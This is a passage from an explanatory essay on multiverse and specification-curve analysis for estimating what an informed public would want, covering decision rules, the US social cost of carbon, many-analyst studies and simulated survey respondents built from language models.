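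Estimates can be separated too finely. Short and colleagues report an argument by the psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad that models with different control variables often have different estimands. By that standard, estimates that hold party identity fixed shouldn't be grouped with those that leave it out, and a similar argument could be made for separating the two thresholds. Splitting the table completely would leave eight estimands with one estimate each and nothing to compare. Someone has to judge which differences are interesting enough to keep apart, because we can't use a statistical test to decide this.

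### Why frequency is not probability

Readers can mistake four estimates out of eight above half for an even chance that an informed public would support reporting. Hall, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports*, call this mistake the *illusion of probability*. They reviewed the charts that researchers use to display multiverses and concluded that histograms and density plots encourage this mistake. A tall bar in a multiverse chart means only that many of the listed specifications gave that result, whereas in most charts of that type it means the outcome is likely.

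The reasoning fails because an analyst chose the specifications rather than drawing them at random from all the reasonable ones. They also aren't independent, since all eight use the same respondents and most pairs share at least one choice. Some may be worse than others. Hall and colleagues recommend a "possibilistic" reading instead. If a result appears even once, a reasonable analysis can produce it, and how often it appears has no bearing on whether it is correct.

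On this reading, a reader would have to look at what the 37 significant specifications out of 1,728 have in common and judge whether it makes them better or worse than the other 1,691. Their 2% share isn't the probability that the hurricane hypothesis is true, because the rare results could be the right ones if they came from the only sound way to measure how feminine a name is. Simonsohn and colleagues still had a good reason to dismiss the hurricane claim, because its support depended on one particular combination of arbitrary choices.

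Under the possibilistic reading, a single bad specification is enough to make a result "possible", so the reading only makes sense to someone who accepts every specification on the list. Rohrer and colleagues add that even then it appeals to few people, because journals value papers that confirm something.

How often a result appears is sometimes useful evidence. If five research groups that distrust each other all put informed support above half, that is better evidence than one group doing so, because the groups are unlikely to share the same mistakes. Five specifications from one analyst may share nearly all their mistakes. Short and colleagues warn that specifications with an influential choice in common can produce almost the same data, so their agreement looks like robustness when it is closer to repetition. They recommend measuring this similarity and publishing it with the results.

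### Rules for deciding

The minister has to do something even if the spread gives no clear answer. Suppose AI systems do not currently report users, and the question is whether they should start. Opponents of reporting then submit two more specifications. They replace a couple of questions in test B with close equivalents, rerun the model, and get 47% and 48%. These are near-copies of estimates already in the table, and neither contains an error.

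| Rule | With eight estimates | With the two near-copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Start if the average is above 50% | Start (50.5%) | Don't start (49.9%) |
| Follow the majority of specifications | Tied, 4 to 4 | Don't start, 6 to 4 |
| Start only if all specifications agree | Don't start | Don't start |
| Use the bounds and avoid the larger error | Start | Start |
| Return to a vote if specifications disagree | Vote | Vote |

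**Averaging.** The eight estimates average 50.5%. Adding the two near-copies lowers the average to 49.9%, which reverses the verdict although nobody has learned anything new about the public. The average is the result one would expect, over many tries, from picking a specification from the list at random. That is a reasonable procedure if the list gives each side a fair chance, but here one side has added extra entries. The median does even worse, although people often recommend it because extreme values have little effect on it. It falls from 50.5% to 48% because the estimates form two clusters with nothing in between.

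Simonsohn and colleagues' rule against redundant specifications is meant for such cases. In their example, an analyst could transform a variable with log(x + 1) or log(x + 1.1), and nobody would want to count both. A knowledge test that shares 14 of its 15 questions with another is just as obviously redundant, but it is harder to say how to treat a test that shares half of them.

Another defence is to average the estimates for each test first and then average the tests, which gives 50.7% with the near-copies included and keeps the original verdict. But the opponents can then dispute the number of tests instead of the number of specifications. If they persuade the analyst that their revised quiz is a separate test C, the three test averages are 54.5%, 46.5% and 47.5%, and the overall figure falls to 49.5%.

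**Following the majority of specifications.** This rule has the same weakness in its simplest form, because adding one near-copy decides the result when the specifications are evenly split. It also treats an estimate of 51% the same as one of 75%. However, an extreme estimate counts no more than any other, so a camp gains nothing by exaggerating.

**Acting only where all agree.** Adding near-copies of a specification doesn't affect this rule, because repeating an objection doesn't make it stronger. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a well-known proposal of this kind by the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The system would act only where those imagined wishes agreed strongly and no strong disagreement countered them,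 and it would need less agreement to hold back from something than to bring it about. This agreement is between people, not between analysts' specifications, and it needn't be unanimous, but the idea that disagreement should lead to restraint applies to specifications too.

One dissenting specification is enough to block a change, so a camp that likes things as they are only has to get one onto the list. The result also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If AI systems already reported their users, the same eight estimates would leave reporting in place. A company that releases a new system has to choose whether it reports users, so there may be no neutral default.

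A government can decide using only the lowest and highest estimates, by comparing how badly each choice could turn out. If it starts reporting, the worst case is that the true figure is 45%, which is 5 points short of half. If it refuses, the worst case is that the true figure is 56%, which is 6 points above half. Refusing carries the larger possible error, so the government should start. Adding near-copies that give 47% and 48% doesn't change this, because both figures are inside the existing range. But a new specification that gives 43% would raise the possible error from starting to 7 points and reverse the decision. The decision therefore depends on the most extreme specification on each side, and adding specifications can widen the range but never narrow it.

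**Returning to a vote.** When the specifications disagree, the government can publish the spread and let the public or parliament decide. Unlike the other four rules, this one makes someone accountable for the decision. But it brings back the problem informed-opinion estimates were meant to solve, because voters are no better informed than before, except for what they learn from the published spread. Support in the ordinary poll was 49%, so opponents of reporting would expect to win a vote. They can force one by getting at least one specification to come out on their side.

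A vote still seems the most defensible rule for a case like this one. The two tests give different results because the camps disagree about what people should know before their opinions count, and no calculation can settle that. It would help voters to see the two ranges separately, with the questions behind each, instead of one average. *The Many Worlds of Analysis* describes a similar ideal for research, in which a task force of experts with rival views can back one model by majority while its report includes every specification that a dissenting member credibly argued for. If instead all the specifications support the same decision, a government loses little by acting on them, provided that both sides had a real chance to add specifications.

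### The social cost of carbon

The United States government has published official estimates of the social cost of carbon under rival assumptions. This cost is the harm, in dollars, that one extra ton of carbon dioxide does over the centuries it stays in the atmosphere. Agencies used it to weigh the costs of a regulation against the climate damage the regulation would prevent. The figure depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which harm counts for less with each year it lies in the future. At a rate of 2.5%, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $8.50 today, compared with $5.20 at 3% and 76 cents at 5%. Economists disagree about the right rate partly because they disagree about what people alive now owe to later generations, so more climate data would not settle the question.

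In 2010 a working group of US federal agencies published four values for the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted that year: $5, $21, $35 and $65. The first three were averages at discount rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5%. The fourth was the 95th percentile at 3%, to represent the chance of much worse damage than expected. Each average gave equal weight to three climate-economy models and five scenarios for growth and emissions. So the working group averaged over rival models of the same damage but reported the results for each discount rate separately. Rival measures and rival idealizations call for roughly the same treatment.

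The working group also called the $21 figure its "central" value, while urging agencies to consider the whole range. Agencies did publish all four values, but they usually used the central one for their headline figures. In the summary tables for its appliance efficiency standards, for example, the Energy Department calculated total benefits with the average at 3%. In rules issued after 2021, the department said it had no single central estimate, but it still used the 3% figure in those tables for presentation. A table of total benefits needs a number, and a reader who looks only at the total will not see the range.

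How much this mattered varied by regulation. Many of the efficiency standards saved consumers more on their energy bills than they cost, so the department could say that it would have reached the same decision with no value for carbon. Those decisions fit the rule of acting where all specifications agree, and the argument over discount rates was irrelevant to them. Where a regulation passed or failed depending on the value of carbon, the choice of a central figure could decide the outcome.

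Reporting the range did little to limit the next government's discretion. President Trump disbanded the working group in 2017, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began counting only damage within the United States, at discount rates of 3% and 7%, which cut the figure for a ton emitted in 2020 to between about $1 and $7. The Biden administration restored the earlier method in 2021, with a value of $51 at 3% and a range from $14 to $152. In 2023 the EPA published new estimates of $120, $190 and $340 at discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%, and treated $190 as central. The biggest changes came from new decisions about whose damage to count and which discount rates to use, and readers could not have anticipated them from an official range that varied only the old rates.

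In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group again. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions in their decisions unless a statute plainly required it, and then to do only the minimum the statute required. Under this guidance, most federal rules have neither a range nor a central value for the climate damage they cause or prevent.

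## Who decides which specifications are included

The official range for the social cost of carbon missed the choices that later changed the figure most, because the officials who drew it up had decided which assumptions to vary. Anyone who publishes a range of informed-opinion estimates also has to decide which specifications to include. A long list will include some that nobody should defend, which makes the answer look more uncertain than it is. Shortening the list avoids this, but it gives whoever does it much of the discretion that publishing a range was meant to limit.

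Researchers argued over this dilemma in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2025. The political scientists Ganslmeier and Vlandas acknowledged both risks in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* and chose a very wide list of specifications. Auspurg replied that a few well-chosen models would have been better.

### Billions of regressions or a few justified ones

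Ganslmeier and Vlandas studied four topics: how generous welfare states are, why countries become democracies, how Chinese regions provide public goods, and why people trust institutions. For welfare generosity, they took 18 factors that earlier research had linked to it and formed every possible combination, 262,143 in all. They ran each combination with seven groups of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity and twelve combinations of technical settings. These 396 million regressions produced nearly all of the paper's 3.6 billion estimates.

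Most of the 18 factors were statistically significant in only 20% to 40% of the estimates, and almost all of them had many significant results in both directions. The results on trust were steadier. Satisfaction with the government, for example, predicted trust in institutions fairly consistently, so the method doesn't make every result look fragile. In *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science*, an article for general readers in The Loop, Ganslmeier and Vlandas say their findings don't mean that nothing is robust. The trust data are also the closest of the four to the data behind informed-opinion estimates, since both come from surveys of individuals. But Ganslmeier and Vlandas pooled every wave of the European Social Survey, so they had far more respondents than the 1,467 in Ahlstrom-Vij's first referendum model.

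To find out which choices mattered, the researchers picked a regression at random, changed one choice, and checked whether the result switched between significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant. They did this 50,000 times. Changing the sample switched the result far more often than changing the control variables. Two other methods, one of them a neural network, also showed that the controls mattered less than the sample and the outcome measure.

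In an informed-opinion estimate, the outcome is people's answer to the policy question, so measuring it differently means wording the question differently. Ahlstrom-Vij's three referendum models and the eight invented estimates on AI systems that report crimes all kept the wording and the sample fixed. If the ranking from these four topics also applies to informed-opinion estimates, those checks did not vary two of the choices most likely to change the answer. The ranking is weaker evidence about knowledge quizzes, because a quiz measures a predictor, and Ganslmeier and Vlandas varied how they measured the outcome but not the predictors.

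Auspurg replied in a letter to the journal that unjustified models can vastly overstate uncertainty and hide robust findings, according to a summary by her institute, Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025). She reanalyzed the link between the share of workers in unions and social spending, and traced much of the variation to models that didn't fit a clear estimand.

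Ganslmeier and Vlandas had already tried dropping regressions in which the factor of interest was closely correlated with a control and, separately, keeping only the best-fitting 10%. They got similar results both times. Auspurg rightly objects to selecting models by fit. A model of the EU referendum would fit much better if it controlled for each person's opinion of the EU, but it would then show almost no effect of information, because information presumably changes votes by changing that opinion.

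In their *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas say that researchers don't agree on which specifications are justified. Auspurg favours fixed-effects models, which compare each country with itself over time, but these can make bias worse. Researchers who study democratization use several rival indices of democracy, and the choice of index can change which factors seem to matter. Ganslmeier and Vlandas also point out that over 65% of the coefficients in Auspurg's restricted set were statistically insignificant, so even her chosen models don't establish a robust link between unions and spending.

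The 65% figure is a good reason to doubt the link between unions and spending, but it doesn't show that analysts' choices caused the instability, which was the point in dispute. An insignificant coefficient means that the data can't rule out zero, and with only 33 countries, that could happen in most models even if they all estimated the same modest positive effect. The better argument in the reply is that theory has to guide which specifications are dropped, and researchers often choose between theories using studies that may be just as fragile.

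Auspurg's advice to fix the estimand first makes sense when people already agree on the question. For an informed-opinion estimate, fixing the estimand means deciding what the public would know, which is what the camps disagree about. If the government narrows the list of specifications by choosing one version of the informed public, it has settled the dispute in private. Running a separate multiverse for each camp's estimand avoids that, though someone still has to decide which estimands to include.

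The economist Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, proposes a "robustness radius", a measure of how far the quantities estimated by a set of robustness checks differ from the quantity estimated in the main analysis. It allows for sampling error and for the overlap between regressions on similar data. In the crime-reporting example, the minister could use it to check whether the supporters' test A and test B differ by more than chance would produce. But the radius is measured from a main specification, so whichever test is not chosen as the main one looks like a failed check.

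### When two choices are equivalent

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) gives analysts a way to prune a list of specifications for stated reasons. Before running the models, the analyst asks whether there is reason to expect the options for each choice to produce different results. One option might measure the concept more accurately, estimate a different effect, or give a more precise estimate, perhaps because it keeps more respondents. The analyst then reaches one of three verdicts.

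| Verdict | What to do with the options | Example for informed opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (Type E) | Put them in the same multiverse | Two civics quizzes of equal length and quality |
| Not equivalent (Type N) | Use the better one, or analyse them separately | A 15-question quiz and four questions taken from it |
| Uncertain (Type U) | Run separate multiverses and treat the results as exploratory | Holding party identity fixed or leaving it out |

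Party identity is a hard case because it could be a cause or an effect of what people know. If people know certain facts because their party talks about them, leaving party out of the model counts some of the party's influence as an effect of knowledge. If people choose a party partly because of what they know, holding party fixed removes some of the effect of knowledge. Both are probably true to some extent. Del Giudice and Gangestad would have the analyst report the two versions separately, as in the two columns of the eight-cell table.

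They use simulated data from a fictional study of whether inflammation causes depression to show the danger of skipping this step. They set the true effect at 0.20 and then analysed the data mechanically, combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of controls and four rules for outliers. The 1,216 results ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, so a reader would have concluded that there was no effect.

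Many of the specifications were bad in ways an analyst could have predicted. Some measured inflammation with a single unreliable biomarker. Others controlled for fatigue, which in the simulation is caused by both inflammation and depression. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, since something has to explain why they are tired. Controlling for fatigue can therefore hide or reverse the real relationship between inflammation and depression. After pruning, two small multiverses remained, one for each plausible account of fatigue's role.

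The number of bad specifications grows quickly as choices are added. If an analyst faces five choices with two options each, and one option in each choice is better, only one of the 32 possible specifications uses the better option every time. With three options each, it is one in 243. The median result across a long list of specifications can therefore mostly reflect mistakes, even when each choice looked harmless.

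Tests A and B don't fit neatly into the three verdicts. They describe different publics, so they have no shared target that one could measure better than the other. The camps also aren't uncertain in the way someone might be about the causes of fatigue, where an experiment could help. The minister can use the equivalence test to see that the two tests shouldn't be mixed and to remove a badly written version of either, but not to choose between them.

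Rohrer and colleagues find the distinctions sensible in theory but expect them to depend heavily on what each researcher knows about the subject and about statistics. They also think uncertain cases will be common in social science. Unless researchers commit to their verdicts in advance, they can decide what counts as equivalent after seeing which verdict helps them, and even honest researchers may end up with different multiverses. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer the worry about cherry-picking by requiring researchers to publish a detailed justification for each verdict, backed by evidence or theory. This constrains researchers because critics can attack a bad reason more easily than an unexplained omission, but it constrains them less when the disagreement is about which facts citizens need, since both sides can give good reasons.

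### Teenagers and screens

Two groups of researchers have already published rival multiverses of the same data. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used specification curves to study digital technology and well-being among adolescents in three large surveys. They found a tiny negative association that explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.06. In 2022, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues ran their own specification curves on the same surveys, but analyzed social media separately from other screen use, and girls separately from boys. For girls and social media, the median associations were between −0.11 and −0.24, roughly two to four times as large.

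Much of this disagreement is about which question to answer. A regulator who wants to limit all screen time should care about the average over all devices and all teenagers. A parent deciding whether a daughter should have Instagram should care more about the second set of figures, which the first analysis combined with the rest. Each group could reach its conclusion without making an arithmetic mistake, and could show the reader a long list of specifications that supported it.

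Del Giudice and Gangestad also criticise Orben and Przybylski for measuring well-being with every combination of questions from longer questionnaires, down to single questions. One of these questionnaires has 25 questions and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in its scores is signal and the rest is noise. A single question from it has an expected reliability of about 0.14. By the standard formula, using one question instead of all 25 would shrink a correlation to about 42% of its size, so −0.10 would become −0.04. The multiverse included more than 15,000 of these shortened measures.

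The questions in a 15-question knowledge quiz can form 32,767 different quizzes, from single questions to the full set. A camp that wanted to show that information makes no difference could run the analysis with all of them. The shorter quizzes would mostly be noisier and their estimated effects would usually be smaller, but the result would look like an unusually thorough check. A government should therefore reject partial quizzes unless someone can explain why the missing questions were bad.

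The screen-time dispute also suggests that even if the government allows only one official multiverse, the losing side may build another from the same survey after publication. Readers can learn a lot by comparing what each side counted as screen use or as knowledge, but very little by comparing the number of specifications.

### Letting many teams supply the specifications

An organiser can give the same data and question to many independent teams and let each analyse them as it thinks best. The list of specifications then comes from what experts would really do, rather than from one analyst's attempt to imagine all the reasonable ones.

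In an early example, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from slightly lower than for lighter-skinned players to nearly three times as high, with a median about 31% higher. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The question's wording also allowed several precise versions, and Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) showed in a reanalysis that much of the variation disappears if one keeps only analyses that plausibly estimate the same quantity.

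A much larger project tested whether such cases are typical. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) assigned at least five analysts to one claim from each of 100 published studies, and published the results in *Nature* as *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. The analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no clear effect in 24% of cases, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20.

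Outright reversals were rare, so these figures are encouraging if a government only needs to know which side has the majority. But a result of "no clear effect" is hard to use when reported support is 49% and a 2-point shift could change the majority. Analysts also confirmed the conclusions of observational studies 13 percentage points less often than those of experiments, and the regression method for estimating informed opinion is observational.

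Expertise didn't explain the disagreements. Analysts who rated their statistical skills highly deviated from the original results about as often as the others, and the researchers who reviewed the analyses didn't find that poor methods were to blame. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that five analysts can't show the full range of possible results, and that the analysts had all seen the original paper, which may have encouraged them to follow its approach or to try a different one.

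The organisers also excluded any study whose claims were too ambiguous to link to a single statistical test. The question "What would the public want if it were informed?" would probably have failed this screening. Teams given only that question would have to decide for themselves what "informed" means, so their results would probably vary more than those in *Nature* did.

Many teams can also share a political leaning. In a 2022 paper, Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke, Alexander Wuttke and their collaborators described an experiment in which 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams ran 1,253 models, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. No two teams made the same main decisions, and the researchers' characteristics seemed to explain very little of the variation in results.

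The economist George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026). They compared teams by their members' views on immigration, which the organisers had recorded before the analysis began. They report that teams in favour of immigration got more positive estimates and teams against it got more negative ones. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd. Five choices together accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Two were about measurement: whether to merge attitudes to different programmes into one score, and whether to measure immigration as the number of foreign-born residents or as yearly arrivals. The other three were which countries to include, whether to use the 2016 survey, and whether to model countries and years as separate levels.

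One explanation for the earlier null result is that the original analysis controlled for the teams' design choices. If researchers' politics affects their results through those choices, holding the choices constant removes that effect. An analyst estimating what an informed public would want faces the same issue when deciding whether to hold party identity constant.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reject the new result. They say that Borjas and Breznau's coding of academic disciplines effectively dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant when those teams are included. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with the critics, adds that the gap appears only after controlling for discipline. Borjas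 and Breznau's own figures mostly support this. Before adjustment, the average estimate was 0.014 for teams in favour of immigration and −0.019 for those against, a gap of 0.033, compared with 0.085 after adjustment.

Both sides then defended themselves with specification curves. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 models and found a significant effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold for significance. According to the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, all of which kept the choices they objected to. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Breznau and Borjas (2026) respond that the critics have given no new evidence that warrants a correction. They add that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust, and they take this as a sign that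 the checkers may be biased too.

The evidence that ideology affected these results is weak. Of the 71 teams, 31 favoured immigration and only nine opposed it, so the coding of four teams can decide the outcome, and Borjas and Breznau call their study exploratory. Analysts' politics may still matter, however, and the lopsided recruitment is a problem for anyone organising an exercise on informed opinion, whichever side is right about these results. If analysts' views do influence their designs, a simple count of specifications will favour whichever side supplied more analysts.

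The organiser could ask other researchers to screen out poor designs. In the immigration experiment, reviewers who hadn't seen the results gave moderate teams the best average score, 0.35 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.03 for teams against immigration and −0.33 for teams in favour. But Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, and that an unusual design could be closer to the truth. Reviewers of knowledge tests would probably accept civics quizzes, because political scientists have used them for decades, but be suspicious of a new quiz about AI and policing.

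A more basic limitation on how teams in these projects can define "informed" is that they work with data someone has already collected. If the survey contains six questions about how Parliament works, a hundred teams can choose among those six, but none can find out who understands false alarms in crime detection. The survey's designer has already made the most important choice by deciding what to ask. To make a real difference, the teams would have to write the knowledge questions before the survey goes out.

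### Agreement among specifications that share assumptions

Even if all the teams agreed, they might not be right. Climate scientists often run several models and note which predictions the models share. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that this agreement alone doesn't show that a prediction is likely to be true, or even that scientists should be much more confident in it. Agreement would settle the matter if at least one model was sure to be right about the question, and it would be strong evidence if the models tended to fail independently. But nobody chose the models to cover the full range of possibilities. They are the ones that research groups happened to build, and the groups share ideas, simplifications and sometimes code.

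Agreement among specifications is weaker evidence when they share mistakes. Suppose that each specification has a 70% chance of putting the majority on the right side, and that a reader starts out thinking either side equally likely. If five specifications make independent mistakes and all put support above half, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five use the same quiz, and the quiz alone determines which side wins, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, the same as for one specification. Real sets fall between these two cases, and their designers rarely know how much the mistakes overlap.

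Auspurg and Brüderl point out in their lecture slides *Theory-Guided Research* that a multiverse analysis tests robustness only within a given set of control variables, so it can't reveal that a variable is missing. For the same reason, agreement between Ahlstrom-Vij's three referendum models can't rule out a shared error.

Parker's argument applies even to teams that distrust each other. Supporters and opponents of crime reporting could write very different quizzes and still use the same regression method. Both would assume that a person who learned more would come to resemble better informed people with the same profile. No choice of quiz, threshold or controls tests that assumption. Gilens's randomized experiments test it in part, and Sturgis's comparison with a deliberative poll also helps. A government would learn more from one such study than from another thousand regressions.

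Climate scientists can support their models with physical theory and check them against past temperatures, so Parker's conclusion about agreement doesn't mean that their predictions are baseless. Estimates of informed opinion have less support of this kind. An analyst can check a model of ordinary votes against an election, but there is no informed vote to check these estimates against.

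## Simulated respondents built from language models

A hundred teams that share one survey can't learn how its respondents would have answered a question it didn't include. An analyst who simulates the respondents with a language model can ask any question, and can change the information supplied to them by adding a few lines of text. Trying a rival definition of "informed" then takes minutes instead of a new survey, but the results are only useful if information changes the simulated answers roughly as it changes real people's.

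### Making and informing a simulated citizen

In the usual technique, *silicon sampling*, the analyst puts a short description of a person into the model's instructions, adds a survey question and records the answer. Repeating the question with hundreds of descriptions produces something that looks like a poll. Jang and colleagues rebuilt a South Korean deliberative poll this way, describing each participant by age, sex, province, occupation and party.

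The descriptions can come from census data or from real people. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains how its researchers gave thousands of survey panel members a "digital twin", a simulated respondent with the same characteristics. The researchers could then see which groups the model got wrong and weight the answers as they would in a real poll. Because of the cost of running the model, they used only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in one survey.

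The analyst produces an informed version by adding facts to the instructions, supplying a briefing with both sides' arguments, or setting up a discussion. In Jang and colleagues' discussions, six simulated citizens took turns for three rounds. On each turn, a citizen received the transcript so far and added two to four sentences. After every round, each citizen answered the policy question again in private. The simulated information effect is the change in support from the first answer to the last.

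Simulating respondents avoids the regression method's assumption about how people change when they learn more, but it assumes that extra text changes a model's answers as it would change a person's. It is also unclear what the "before" stage represents, because a model's training text covers most policies in far more detail than an ordinary citizen knows. Giving the model a description of a farmer from Ulsan may not stop it from using that extra knowledge.

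### Choices peculiar to language models

The analyst still has to decide which facts count and how to word the question. With simulation, the analyst must also choose the model, the wording of the instructions, the amount of personal detail, the temperature, the answer format, and the text that counts as information.

*Temperature* controls how random a language model's answers are. The model gives each possible answer a score and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose "support" scores 0.4 higher than "oppose" for a simulated person. If the model simulated that person a thousand times, about 60% of the copies would support the policy at a temperature of 1, about 69% at 0.5, and nearly all of them as the temperature approached 0.

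Temperature doesn't fully explain why simulated publics are so often nearly unanimous. Jang and colleagues asked 640 simulated Koreans eight questions from national surveys. When asked whether to promote flexible work for parents or raise parental leave benefits, 100% of the simulated public chose flexible work, compared with 61% of real respondents. The average gap from the real surveys was 31 points at both a temperature of 0 and a temperature of 1.

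Adding personal detail helped only up to a point. The average gap was 41 points with no description and 30 with sex, age, education and region, but adding a full life story as well left it at 31. The simulated Koreans were also too alike. When two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region ranked their top choices from a list, they picked the same pair at most 8% of the time, while two simulated ones did so 46% to 47% of the time.

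The answer format can change which policy seems popular. When the simulated Koreans had to choose between two housing policies, 98% picked easier loans over special schemes for newlyweds. But fewer than 3% put either policy in their top two when they received the original questionnaire, which had a longer list of options.

### One dataset and 252 configurations

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter. He had language models predict how each of 85 real people had answered two psychological scales, one on whether people generally get what they deserve ("just world") and one comparing gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. He tested 252 configurations, which combined nine models, two or four settings per model for temperature or reasoning effort, three levels of demographic detail,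 and three ways to present the questions.

He judged the configurations by whether they ranked people correctly, reproduced the spread of answers, and recovered the correlation between the two scales. The distance in the table is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution.

| Criterion | Benchmark | Simulated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real scores, just world | 1 if perfect | −0.24 to 0.40 |
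| Correlation with real scores, gut feelings | 1 if perfect | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from real distribution, just world | 0.05 between two halves of the real sample | 0.04 to 0.36 (middle 95%) |
| Distance from real distribution, gut feelings | 0.03 between two halves of the real sample | 0.03 to 0.12 (middle 95%) |
| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 among the real people | −0.40 to 0.78 |

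Cummins found no set of choices that worked well on every criterion. Configurations that ranked people better on the just-world scale tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the scales. The most accurate estimate of that correlation, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature gave −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

Eighty-five people is a small sample, so the human benchmark is itself uncertain. When Cummins split the real people into halves, one half's correlation typically differed from the other's by 0.24, about as much as the simulated samples' did (0.26). By a rough calculation, chance alone would spread the correlations from this many samples of 85 between about −0.1 and 0.5, but the actual range across configurations is twice as wide. The seven configurations that did best against the human halves gave the model little or no demographic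 information, so they can't have succeeded by simulating the individuals.

Cummins's second study used 500 respondents from a 2016 American election survey to repeat a well-known demonstration by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. They had reported in 2023 that simulated answers reproduced the pattern of relationships between traits such as age, party and vote. In their data, the simulated pattern correlated with the real one at 0.72. Cummins tried 66 configurations, and the 53 that produced enough usable answers gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The model and settings that gave the best result had done worse than about three-quarters of the configurations at recovering the relationship in his first study. An analyst therefore can't justify a configuration by showing that it worked on another subject.

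*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Moon and colleagues in which neither describing a person to the model nor fine-tuning it (training it further on survey data) reproduced the correlations in a large international survey. A simulated sample can get the average answer to each question right and still get the correlations between answers wrong. This is a problem for using the regression method on simulated data, because that method depends on how knowledge correlates with support.

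### Rebuilding the Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Its members answered a survey at the start, again after presentations and study materials that both sides helped prepare, and again after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues repeated the exercise with six language models. For each model they created 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age.

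The figures below are the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side. For the last column, the researchers added a line before the discussion telling each agent which side the real respondent had taken.

| | Before information | After reading | After discussion | After discussion, with real starting side stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 | 59 | – |
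| GPT-6-sol | 47 | 41 | 44 | 51 |
| GPT-6-luna | 70 | 63 | 45 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43 | 39 | 49 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29 | 34 | 31 | 43 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51 | 35 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89 | 61 | 43 | 53 |

The first column is the most damaging because it shows support before any briefing or discussion. Initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5 was close enough to the panel that chance could explain the gap. The models did better at ordering groups. Where real men and women, or supporters of different parties, differed by more than 5 points, the agents usually differed in the same direction. But a designer who wanted a particular starting figure could have got nearly any result by choosing the model.

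After reading, support fell in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, while the panel's rose by 2. The agents read only two summaries, which the researchers wrote, each about 340 Korean characters long. The case for resuming included the 1.6 trillion won already spent, and the case for halting included the 3.8 million people living within 30 km of the site. One summary may have been more persuasive than the other despite their equal length, and real panel members had much more to read. Some of the fall may therefore come from these particular texts rather than from the models.

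After the discussion, all six models had a majority for halting, though GPT-4.1-mini's was so narrow that it was practically a tie. The real panel recommended resuming. The agents' discussion had surprisingly little effect. When each agent received only its own earlier statements, the final figures were within 9 points of those from the discussion.

A small change in the instructions could matter more than an argument. The researchers gave agents the same argument against their position but varied how they labeled it. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to the agent itself, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant.

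The apparent improvement in the last column of the table, where five models now had majorities for resuming, came mostly from agents taking the side the instructions gave them. The extra line therefore fed the real survey's answer back into the simulation. A designer could easily present that line as a way to keep the agents in character.

All six models correctly gave the panel's recommendation when asked directly, so their training data may have included the poll's result. The researchers then replaced the plant's name with an invented one, and no model came more than 2 points closer to the real result.

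Six models from four companies all favoured halting after the discussion, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation, just as agreement between rival regressions that use the same quiz isn't. The six runs shared the same summaries, instructions and method of discussion, and the companies presumably trained their models on much of the same text. Another reason for caution is that when *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared whole sets of answers from six models with those of real Americans in two surveys, all six models departed from the real respondents in a similar way.

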